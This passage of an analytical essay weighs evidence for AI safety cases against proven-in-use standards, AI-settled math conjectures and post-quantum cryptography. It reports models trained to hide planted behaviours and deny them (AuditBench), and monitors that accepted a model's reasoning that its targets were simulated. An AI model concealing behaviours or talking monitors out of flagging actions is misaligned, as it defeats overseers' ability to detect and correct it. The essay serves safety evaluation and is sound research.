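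*AuditBench* (2026) also found that detection depends on how a behaviour was planted. Its 56 models each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, and had been trained not to admit it. An automated investigator had more success with models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than with those that learned it from demonstrations. If detection varies this much between two ways of planting the same behaviour, researchers should expect it to vary at least as much between planted and natural faults.

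This can greatly reduce the value of a clean report. If testers clear 90 per cent of sound models and miss 10 per cent of planted faults, a clean report appears to have a likelihood ratio of 9. But if they miss 70 per cent of natural faults, the ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3.

The company that wants to test its outside specialists with an altered copy of its model should therefore make several copies. It could hide the hacking skill by a different method in each and mix in ordinary training data each time. If the specialists caught all the copies, they would be less likely to be detecting a side effect of one method. The company could also give them older models that turned out to have a fault nobody had planted, although few such models exist and the specialists may already have read about them.

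### "Proven in use"

Safety standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic control systems, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, allow the manufacturer of a new product to argue that a component is "proven in use", citing its service history in place of some of the evidence normally required from its development. The component must be the same or nearly the same, the conditions of use must closely match the earlier ones, and the manufacturer must have reliable records of any failures. The manufacturer must also analyse how any changes affect safety.

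For the most critical vehicle functions, ISO 26262 sets a limit of one dangerous incident per billion hours, at 70 per cent confidence. Demonstrating this takes 1.2 billion hours of service without an incident, because the natural logarithm of 0.3 is about −1.2. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate that in three years.

The European rocket Ariane 5 shows why unchanged use matters as much as unchanged design. Its guidance software had worked reliably on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and on its first flight in 1996 a number in the software became too large for the space reserved for it. The guidance system shut down, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch.

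A new language model meets few of these conditions, while the ordinary software around it may meet most of them:

| Condition | New model | Access-control software kept from the last release |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged design | No, because training has changed the weights | Yes, if the code and settings are the same |
| Unchanged use | Seldom, because users give a more capable model new tasks and tools | Largely, unless the new model can attack it |
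| Reliable failure records | Only as good as the monitoring | Usually better, since a break-in is easier to define than harmful help |
| Enough service | None at release | Possibly years |

The amount of service is the easiest condition for an AI developer to meet after release. A model that receives a billion queries a day would handle 1.2 billion in about 29 hours, but the count starts again with each new model.

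Even if a model stays the same, its use can no longer be counted as unchanged when attackers keep learning. A year without a successful attack is evidence that last year's attackers failed, but it is weaker evidence that attackers will fail next year, when they may have better tools, including newer models from other companies.

The company could therefore use a proven-in-use argument for its login system. It could perhaps also use one for a monitor that it has not retrained, after checking that the monitor still detects dangerous requests to the new model. The previous model's year without incidents is very weak evidence for the capability claim if the new model is better at hacking.

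## How often well-supported conjectures have been false

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled a series of mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Experts had long held views about most of them, based on the same kinds of evidence that safety cases use, such as checked cases, heuristic models, analogies and failed searches. The results give some idea of how reliable such evidence is. Most experts were right about the Riemann hypothesis, but many were wrong about how fast a computer can multiply matrices.

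### The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis

In 2023 Gowers described mathematicians as "quietly confident" that the Riemann hypothesis was true, though less sure of it than of Goldbach's conjecture.

Computers have checked every non-trivial zero of the zeta function with an imaginary part between 0 and about 3 × 10¹². All of these roughly 12 trillion zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. But there are reasons to expect any zero off the line to be near an unusually high peak in the function's size, and such peaks are rare. Andrew Odlyzko searched regions where an exception seemed more likely. For example, he examined 175 million consecutive zeros around the 10²⁰th and found none off the line.

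Odlyzko stayed neutral. Gowers reports that a very large counterexample would not have especially surprised him. Odlyzko warned that the zeta function approaches its long-run behaviour so slowly that even the zeros around the 10²⁰th do not represent what happens much higher up. For example, how widely the function's size varies near height T depends on ln ln T, the logarithm of the logarithm of T. This is about 3.4 at the top of the fully checked range and 3.8 near the 10²⁰th zero. It doesn't reach twice 3.8 until T has more than 800 digits.

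The match with random matrices was a more demanding test. If the zeros were scattered at random along the line, many would lie very close together. The random-matrix model predicts that pairs a tenth of the average spacing apart are only about 3 per cent as common as in a random scatter, and pairs half the average spacing apart about 59 per cent as common. The zeros Odlyzko computed followed the predicted curve closely. The model also led to predictions about the zeros that nobody could have guessed without it, and computation strongly supported them.

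Peter Sarnak pointed out that mathematicians had proved many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis without assuming it, and had disproved none. They had also proved that at least 40 per cent of the zeros are on the critical line. Gowers reports a colleague's argument that the 40 per cent result is better evidence than it looks. A natural set of zeros should either lie entirely on the line or scatter around it, and it is hard to imagine one that lies mostly but not entirely on the line. This argument is weaker than the random-matrix evidence because it depends on what people can imagine.

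Alpöge's proof in November 2026 showed that the majority had been right. Odlyzko's caution was still reasonable, because he was judging how much one could infer about larger zeros from the computed ones.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in total. For 2 × 2 matrices that makes eight, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works on larger matrices, which can be cut into four blocks, then each block into four more, and so on. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices then takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, instead of 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion. The number of operations grows roughly as n^2.807.

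The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist William Gasarch, lists the upper bounds that researchers found:

| Date | Upper bound on ω | Source of the method |
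|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2012 | 2.37286 | Vassilevska Williams |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Google DeepMind's AI |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's AI |

From 1990 to August 2026, the best upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, fell by less than 0.005. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers nevertheless expected the true value to be 2. Nobody knew of a reason ω had to be greater than 2. The best lower bounds were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², which don't rule out an exponent of 2. In 2005 Henry Cohn and colleagues had proposed two conjectures, either of which would have implied that ω is 2, but nobody had proved either.

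None of this was strong evidence that the exponent ω was 2. The upper bound would have fallen from 3 to 2.37 in much the same way if ω had been 2.25 or 2.3, so its fall had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The weak lower bounds were also expected, because researchers could rarely prove strong ones for any problem. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. He doubted it because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a higher value either.

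On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. The proof is by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem sets a minimum on the resources these networks need, and the repeated compression would eventually go below it. The proof covers methods built from arithmetic operations. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that methods that work on individual bits might still do better.

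Maier suggests that the result explains why decades of work stalled near 2.37. This can only be part of the explanation, because 2.25 is well below 2.37 and AI closed that gap within weeks.

### Other conjectures settled in 2026

A day before the matrix result, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P is not equal to NP. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from an n-by-n grid of numbers. Both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts half of them and the permanent adds them all. The determinant is easy to compute, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson explains that the new lower bounds establish this, although they are far below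 the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, also proved true. The conjecture is that if a polynomial of degree d takes bits as inputs, always has a value between 0 and 1, and is not nearly constant, then at least one input bit has a substantial influence on the value, however many bits there are. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs by reading vastly fewer bits than an ordinary computer. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved it with a Claude model, with a minimum influence of about 1/d⁶. Before this proof, researchers had proved many special cases, and most specialists doubted that such a quantum advantage existed.

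Other widely held beliefs turned out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refuted a stronger version of it. Anthropic refuted two more conjectures about how hard problems are:

- **3SUM** asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps, and the conjecture was that no method could lower the exponent. Anthropic's algorithm takes about n^1.9992.
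- **All-pairs shortest paths** asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The conjectured exponent was 3, and Anthropic's algorithm lowered it to 2.9995.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier on why he believed these three conjectures. His main reason for all three was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which he had already called "not mathematical evidence". He also wished for something like the theorem that 3-SAT is NP-complete, but doubted that anyone would find it.

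Gasarch also counted one success, the Unique Games Conjecture, which an AI proof confirmed in October. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each condition links two variables, and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. It states that distinguishing puzzles where you can satisfy nearly all the conditions from those where you can satisfy hardly any is as hard as any problem in NP.

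| What most experts expected | Evidence they had | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-trivial zeta zeros lie on the line | Trillions of zeros, random-matrix predictions, proved analogues and consequences | "Quietly confident", but not certain | True |
| ω is 2 | No known obstacle, falling upper bounds, simplicity | "Extreme confidence" among some | False: it is 9/4 |
| The permanent is hard to compute (VP ≠ VNP) | Failed searches, resemblance to P ≠ NP | Widely believed | True |
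| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Proofs of special cases | Most specialists expected it | True |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | Failed searches | Widely believed | False |
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | Failed searches, 15 to 20 equivalent problems | Widely believed | False: at most n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths takes about n³ steps | Failed searches, 15 to 20 equivalent problems | Widely believed | False: at most n^2.9995 |
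| No clear majority on Unique Games | A proof of a weaker version, failed searches | Divided | True |

### What separated the successes from the failures

Experts had a clear expectation about seven of the eight conjectures, and were right about three and wrong about four. Of the seven, only the Riemann hypothesis had support that included many precise predictions that could easily have failed. The evidence for the conjectures that proved false was mostly that nobody had found anything better.

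When a search for a faster algorithm fails, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − e), as it is when a tester fails to bring out a model's skill, but here e is the probability that the searchers would have found an algorithm if one existed. The searchers missed algorithms for 3-SAT, 3SUM and shortest paths, so e was lower than decades of effort by talented people had made it look. The 3-SAT algorithm did not have to be very complicated. Researchers posted simplified versions within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a still simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

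Having many equivalent problems gives a conjecture only limited support. Researchers working on any of the 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM were also testing the 3SUM conjecture, which makes e somewhat higher. But these problems are not separate pieces of evidence, because one algorithm refuted the conjecture for all of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies many statements about the difficulty of other problems, but these had a similar weakness as evidence, because researchers had no independent proof of most of them. They had separately proved many of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis.

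Elegance was a poor guide to the true answer. Gasarch calls a number "pretty" if it is simple enough to be a plausible final answer, as the exponents 2 and 9/4 are. Before 2020, some researchers thought no fast algorithm for a version of the travelling salesman problem could guarantee a tour less than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. A new algorithm then improved on 1.5 by about 10⁻³⁶. For multiplying two n-digit numbers, n log n steps looked like a natural limit until OpenAI beat it slightly in 2026. The true answer to a natural question may well be simple, as 9/4 is, but there are usually several simple candidates.

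The conjectures that failed also left little or no margin between what they claimed and the best algorithms then known. The 3SUM conjecture ruled out even the tiniest reduction in the exponent, and Anthropic's algorithm reduces it by 0.0008. That would not have refuted a conjecture that 3SUM needs at least n^1.9 steps. For a list of a trillion numbers, the algorithm saves about 2 per cent, before counting its overheads. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) likewise predicts that the 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the programs that people use in practice. The VP ≠ VNP conjecture left a much larger margin. It required only that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grow faster than every fixed power of n, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ.

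The Riemann hypothesis is also exact, since a single zero off the line would refute it, but the evidence for it has been unusually precise. The riskiest conjectures seem to be exact claims that rest on a failed search. This pattern was found after the fact in a few cases, so it needs testing on conjectures that are still open. There is good reason to expect it, though, because a search that would probably find a large improvement may easily miss a tiny one.

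The outside specialists' two-week search gave the company evidence of this kind about its new language model. The evidence weakly supports the claim that no prompt will ever get the model to give any help with a cyberattack. It better supports a claim with some margin, such as that the model won't save a skilled attacker more than a stated number of hours.

### Why the count is not an error rate

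If experts are well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the conjectures in which they have 90 per cent confidence will be true. If they had been that confident in each of the seven conjectures, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of four or more being false would have been about 0.3 per cent. Four or more failures might therefore seem to show that experts were badly overconfident.

But with only seven cases, four failures would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample. They are not, because some conjectures are much easier to settle than others. Refuting a claim that a problem is hard requires finding only one fast algorithm, while proving it requires ruling out every possible one, which researchers had rarely managed before November 2026.

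In an example with invented numbers, experts believe 100 conjectures of this kind, and 90 are true. If researchers settle half of the false ones but only 2 per cent of the true ones, they will refute five and prove about two. Nearly three quarters of the settled conjectures will be false, even though the experts were right about 90 of the original 100.

Memory adds another bias, because people are more likely to remember a famous conjecture that failed than a minor one that turned out as expected, and few people keep a list of the minor ones. The many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians later proved were all successful predictions, but they appear in the table only as part of the evidence for one conjecture. A fairer test would be to record experts' probabilities for many open conjectures now and score them as the conjectures are resolved.

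The selection problem makes the number of failed conjectures a poor guide to how often experts are wrong, but it does not make their arguments for those conjectures any stronger. Aaronson could see that the case for an exponent of 2 was weak before anyone knew the answer.

### Whether expert agreement adds evidence

An outsider who cannot judge the mathematics will reasonably give weight to what experts believe, but how much weight depends on how the experts came to believe it. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue against the view that only proofs convince mathematicians. Some become highly convinced by examples or another mathematician's word, and some are not fully convinced by a proof they have read. Some check every result they use in their own papers, but many trust published theorems because checking everything would take too long. Mathematicians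 also differ considerably in how they judge the same argument.

Reputation can affect these judgements too. In experiments that Inglis and Mejia-Ramos published in 2009, research mathematicians rated some arguments as more persuasive when a famous mathematician's name was attached. This may be sensible, since a good mathematician is less likely to have missed a mistake. But if one respected person's opinion persuades nine others, the ten opinions are not independent.

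Agreement among experts can be much weaker evidence when they rely on the same argument. Suppose each of ten experts is right 80 per cent of the time, and nine of them believe a conjecture. If they reached their views independently, nine votes for and one against have a likelihood ratio of 4⁸, or about 65,000. If all nine rely on the same argument, and that argument is right 80 per cent of the time, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

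Gasarch has polled computer scientists on whether P equals NP. The share who thought the two were different rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. Most of this rise seems to come from fewer people declining to choose. In 2002, 22 of the 100 respondents gave no opinion and only 9 thought that P equals NP. Among the 70 who answered either way, 87 per cent thought P and NP were different, almost the same share as in 2019. The respondents were also volunteers who had read many of the same papers, so even a real increase in confidence would not have been much new evidence.

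Agreement about whether a conjecture is true is also a poor guide to how soon someone will settle it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future. It was disproved ten years later. The timing of the Riemann hypothesis proof also surprised people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

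Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P is not equal to NP, but they disagree about when a proof will come. After the results of November 2026, Aaronson felt for the first time that one was not far off. Eight days later Fortnow, who had seen the same results, advised readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect a proof soon.

Expert agreement adds little for someone who already knows the evidence the experts used, except some protection against misreading it. It adds more if the experts had different evidence or recorded their views before talking to one another. If five reviewers approve the company's safety case after reading the same report on the specialists' two-week search, their agreement cannot make up for anything the specialists missed.

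## Cryptography as a practice built on unproved claims

The encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages depends on hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors. The evidence for these assumptions is that searches for an efficient algorithm have failed. Most of the hardness conjectures refuted in the autumn of 2026 were based on the same kind of evidence.

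A proof that factoring is hard would also prove that P ≠ NP, because anyone can check a factorisation quickly by multiplying. But even if P ≠ NP were proved, factoring could still be easy, or hard only for rare numbers. A bank needs nearly every number it generates to be hard to factor. A cipher called the one-time pad does not rely on any problem being hard, but its key must be as long as all the messages it will ever protect, so few people can use it.

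Cryptography is the closest precedent for an AI safety case that has to hold against attackers. A reactor's safety case deals mostly with wear, accidents and human error, whereas a cipher has to withstand codebreakers who look for the weakest point in its design and may keep quiet after finding it. The cryptographer claims that no method available to an attacker will work, and an AI company makes the same kind of claim about its language model.

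### Moving the doubt into one statement

Cryptographers first try to make a whole system depend on a single assumption. They do this with a security reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the system could also solve the underlying problem. Michael Rabin published an early example in 1979. In his scheme, the sender encrypts a number x by squaring it and taking the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes.

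If you had a machine that decrypts such messages by finding square roots, you could use it to factor N. Suppose N is 77 and you pick 10 at random. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, as do the squares of 32, 45 and 67. You give the machine only 23, so its answer can't depend on which of the four you picked. If it returns 45, the difference between 45 and 10 is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, a factor of N. An answer of 32 also gives a factor, but 10 and 67 don't. Each attempt therefore works half the time, and 20 attempts would all fail only about once in a million.

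So if factoring is hard, no such machine exists. The proof leaves open whether factoring is hard, but mathematicians can study that question without knowing anything about the scheme. RSA is far more widely used, but nobody has proved that breaking it requires factoring.

A reduction also covers only the attacks that its authors modelled. Rabin's proof covers an attacker who only eavesdrops. The proof turns any method of decrypting messages into a method of factoring N, so an attacker who can persuade the key's owner to decrypt chosen messages and return the results can use them to factor N.

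### Choosing a key size

Since nobody knows how hard factoring really is, designers set key sizes from the best attack they know. For large numbers without special structure, the best published algorithm for ordinary computers is the number field sieve. The number of steps it takes to factor N is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The formula leaves out a factor that is hard to calculate, so designers compare it with a real factorisation. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit (829-bit) number in about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. The formula gives about 2⁷⁹ steps for that number and about 2¹¹⁷ for a 2,048-bit number, so the longer number should take about 230 billion times as much work.

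| Length of N | Work compared with 829 bits | Estimated core-years |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | 2,700 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 | 540,000 |
| 2,048 bits | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3,072 bits | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |

An attacker with a million cores could factor a 1,024-bit number in about six months, so that length is too short. With a billion cores, a 2,048-bit number would take about 630,000 years. But if someone made the algorithm a million times faster, the same attack would take about eight months. A designer who wants a margin against such an improvement can use 3,072 bits instead of 2,048, which multiplies the attacker's work by nearly 4 million, while the key's owner needs only about three times as long for their calculations.

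Designers need the margin because such estimates have been badly wrong. In 1977 a column in *Scientific American* challenged readers to factor a 129-digit number and gave an estimate of 40 quadrillion years for numbers of about that size. A team with about 600 volunteers factored it in 1994. That same year, Peter Shor published an algorithm that would factor numbers efficiently on a large quantum computer, and no practical key length protects against it. A margin protects against gradual improvement in known methods, but a new kind of method can make it worthless.

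### NIST's public selection

Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break real keys with Shor's algorithm, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if one is built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore began looking for replacements for the vulnerable algorithms in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE.

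NIST asked for complete public designs and accepted 69 for the first round. Each team had to explain its assumption and estimate how much computation the best known attacks would take. NIST set its security targets by comparison. At the lowest level, breaking a scheme should be at least as hard as finding a 128-bit key for AES, a standard cipher, which NIST estimated would take about 2¹⁴³ basic operations. Anyone could then attack the designs. Researchers broke several within weeks, and NIST narrowed the field over successive rounds, weighing how well people understood each underlying problem against speed and key size.

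Researchers examine claimed attacks just as closely. *That IACR preprint* (Aaronson, 2024) discusses a quantum algorithm for lattice problems that the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced that April. Lattices are regular grids of points, and most of the leading candidates are based on them. Chen withdrew the claim after a bug was found. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes a similar claim from this summer. By 15 August, three researchers had proved that no repair to the analysis could make the algorithm work, because it discarded information it needed.

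The process also eliminated two candidates that had looked strong. One was Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 that relied on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations. NIST had made it a finalist. In February 2022, after the scheme had received about 17 years of scrutiny, Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

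SIKE was based on a 2011 design in which two people take secret walks through a network of elliptic curves. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE users had to reveal where their secret walk sent certain points, and the attack exploited this with a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997. In the 11 years since the design appeared, nobody attacking it had thought to apply that theorem.

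Years of survival are weak evidence by themselves. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini derived a result for software which implies that someone who knew only that Rainbow had lasted 17 years should have given it even odds of lasting another 17. The number of years also doesn't measure how many people tried to break a scheme or what they knew. Cryptanalysts had to divide their attention among 69 candidates, and some designs may have survived partly because few people had studied them.

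### Backups and combinations

Three of the four schemes that NIST selected in July 2022 relied on structured lattices. The fourth, now called SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, which scramble data into short fingerprints. NIST chose it so that signatures would not depend entirely on lattices, although its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the main lattice scheme. Later that year NIST asked for more signature designs, preferably not based on structured lattices.

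In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup to ML-KEM, its main standard for agreeing on secret keys. ML-KEM uses lattices, while HQC uses error-correcting codes, and NIST said this different mathematical approach would provide an alternative if ML-KEM proved vulnerable. Classic McEliece, another code-based scheme, has a longer record because its basic design dates from 1978, but its smallest public key takes about 261,000 bytes.

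Users can also run two schemes together. The major browsers now use a hybrid that derives each session's key from both ML-KEM and X25519, an older scheme based on elliptic curves. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) explains that an eavesdropper has to break both schemes to read the traffic. If the new scheme turns out to be as weak as SIKE, users are no worse off than before against ordinary computers.

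In a hybrid of elliptic-curve cryptography and ML-KEM, only ML-KEM protects the traffic against a large quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic curves. If one advance defeats both halves, the hybrid gives less protection than it seems to. The same is true of an AI company's safeguards if they share a flaw.

### The lattice algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal Claude model. The most prominent, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank*, attacks a structured version of the learning with errors problem.

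A tiny example shows how the problem works. All sums keep only the remainder on division by 17, and each published answer may be off by 1:

- 3a + 5b ≈ 14
- 8a + 3b ≈ 1

The secret values are a = 4 and b = 7, which give exactly 13 and 2. Ignoring the errors and solving the equations by ordinary algebra gives a = 1 and b = 9. With hundreds of unknowns, no one knows of an efficient way to handle the errors.

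The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns, in two blocks of 256. Within a block, the designers reuse one random list of 256 multipliers, shifted for each equation and with some signs reversed. This structure makes the keys smaller. ML-KEM's public key takes 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 at the same security level for FrodoKEM, which lacks this structure. But the repetition also creates a pattern that an attacker might exploit.

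The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined the papers before their release. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes it as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time for a fixed rank as n^O(log n). This is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of n.

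Such an algorithm must eventually become faster than an exponential one as n grows, but this may happen only at an enormous n. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of 50 × (log₂ n)², where the 50 is an invented constant. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2³²⁰⁰. At n = 16,384, the new attack is faster, taking 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ steps while the old one takes 2¹⁶³⁸⁴.

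ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main signature standard, keep n at 256 and gain security by raising the rank, k. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later note by Aaronson that the computation the attack requires also grows exponentially in a polynomial of the rank. Raising k therefore makes the attack much harder. CIRG calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions, and that the older attacks, though also far out of reach, need vastly fewer. The new attack also needs a large quantum computer. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, put the requirement at billions of error-corrected qubits or more.

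*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists the schemes whose security analysis the result could affect. The table also includes the main alternatives.

| Scheme | Purpose | Hard problem | Effect of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Agreeing on keys | Learning with errors on structured lattices | Weakens the long-term case, no practical attack |
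| ML-DSA | Signatures | Learning with errors on structured lattices | Weakens the long-term case, no practical attack |
| FN-DSA | Signatures | NTRU, another structured lattice problem | Analysis needs reassessment, no practical attack |
| FrodoKEM | Agreeing on keys | Learning with errors on unstructured lattices | None known |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Breaking hash functions | None, as it does not use lattices |
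| HQC | Agreeing on keys | Decoding error-correcting codes | None, as it does not use lattices |

Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, though other researchers had recently used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to slightly speed up such attacks on structured lattices. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those lattices.

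Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told*, before the paper was out, that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He had asked in 2022 why NIST did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. Three days after the papers appeared, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. The two positions are compatible because users of ML-KEM don't need the assumption that has failed for these lattices, which is that quantum attacks slow down exponentially as n grows. They need only the narrower claim that nobody can break ML-KEM at n = 256, and the evidence for that is still good.

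The evidence that the lattice standards are secure is weaker than it was. The algorithm exploits the kind of structure that the standards use, and CIRG expects it to improve soon. Anthropic reported lower long-term confidence in structured lattices but still rated both standards among the strongest available. SIKE's users had no such warning before that scheme was broken.

### Planning for replacement

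CIRG advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It also recommends the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems whose owners can quickly replace a broken scheme. It wants NIST to standardise more kinds of scheme, even if they are less efficient.

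NIST had already set dates for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. It plans to discourage their use after 2030 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, 2026) and forbid it under its standards after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). These algorithms are hardest to replace in hardware. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns that owners may never be able to update the signature checks built into some devices. It advises them to list every place where they use cryptography and to buy equipment with spare memory and processing power for future algorithms.

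A second discovery has since made the move more urgent. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Both companies now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

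### What an AI safety case can borrow

An AI developer can adopt the habit of making a system's safety depend on a few explicit claims, but it will seldom have a reduction that connects the system's safety to those claims. Nobody has proved that getting dangerous help past a monitor requires solving a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. The developer has to argue for each link instead, and each one is another place where the argument could be wrong.

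Claims in AI safety cases are also much less precise than those in cryptography. Anyone who breaks ML-KEM can prove it by producing a secret key, but no such test establishes whether a model gives "real help" with a cyberattack. If a company specified the model version, the exercises and the number of hours saved that would count as real help, outsiders could refute its claim, although that claim would be less interesting than "the model is safe".

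AI developers can adopt cryptography's practice of publishing systems for others to attack only in part. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An AI safeguard has no equivalent of the key, a small secret that protects the whole system and that the owner can change at will. If the company published its model's weights for attack, users could remove the safeguards and keep their copies forever. If it published its hacking exercises, later models might learn the answers in training.

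Cryptographers don't publish everything at once, as the joint statement shows, but they can usually publish the design and withhold the attack for a while. The company could publish its claims and test methods, give outside specialists controlled access and a reward for breaking the safeguards, and keep successful prompts private until it had fixed the problem. This gives weaker evidence than open attack, because the company chooses who may try. Outsiders should at least learn how many people tried, for how long and with what access. CIRG asks AI laboratories for the same information about their attempts to break cryptography, including which systems they failed to break. Without this information, nobody can estimate the chance that the search would have found a weakness.

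Key-size margins carry over least well to AI safety. A longer RSA key requires a little more computation from its owner and millions of times more from an attacker. AI developers know of no setting with that effect. A stricter monitor may block more attacks, but it also blocks more honest requests, and nobody has a formula for how much harder it makes the next attack. The nearest equivalent is the buffer Buhl and colleagues propose.

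RSA has stayed essentially the same since 1977, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so a model may be retired before outsiders have studied it properly. A company can get more from long scrutiny of what it keeps between models, such as its access controls, monitor design and testing methods, but it must check that each still works with the new model.

Diversity and replacement are easier for AI developers to borrow from cryptography. Some of Anthropic's monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that its targets were simulated, so a second monitor that reads the same reasoning may add little. A monitor that sees only the model's actions, or a limit on which systems the model can reach, would fail for different reasons. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours if it has kept an older model ready and decided beforehand what evidence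 would make it switch. This is much faster than a manufacturer can replace the chips in a million devices, but the company loses the option once it releases the model's weights.

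## Putting a number on confidence

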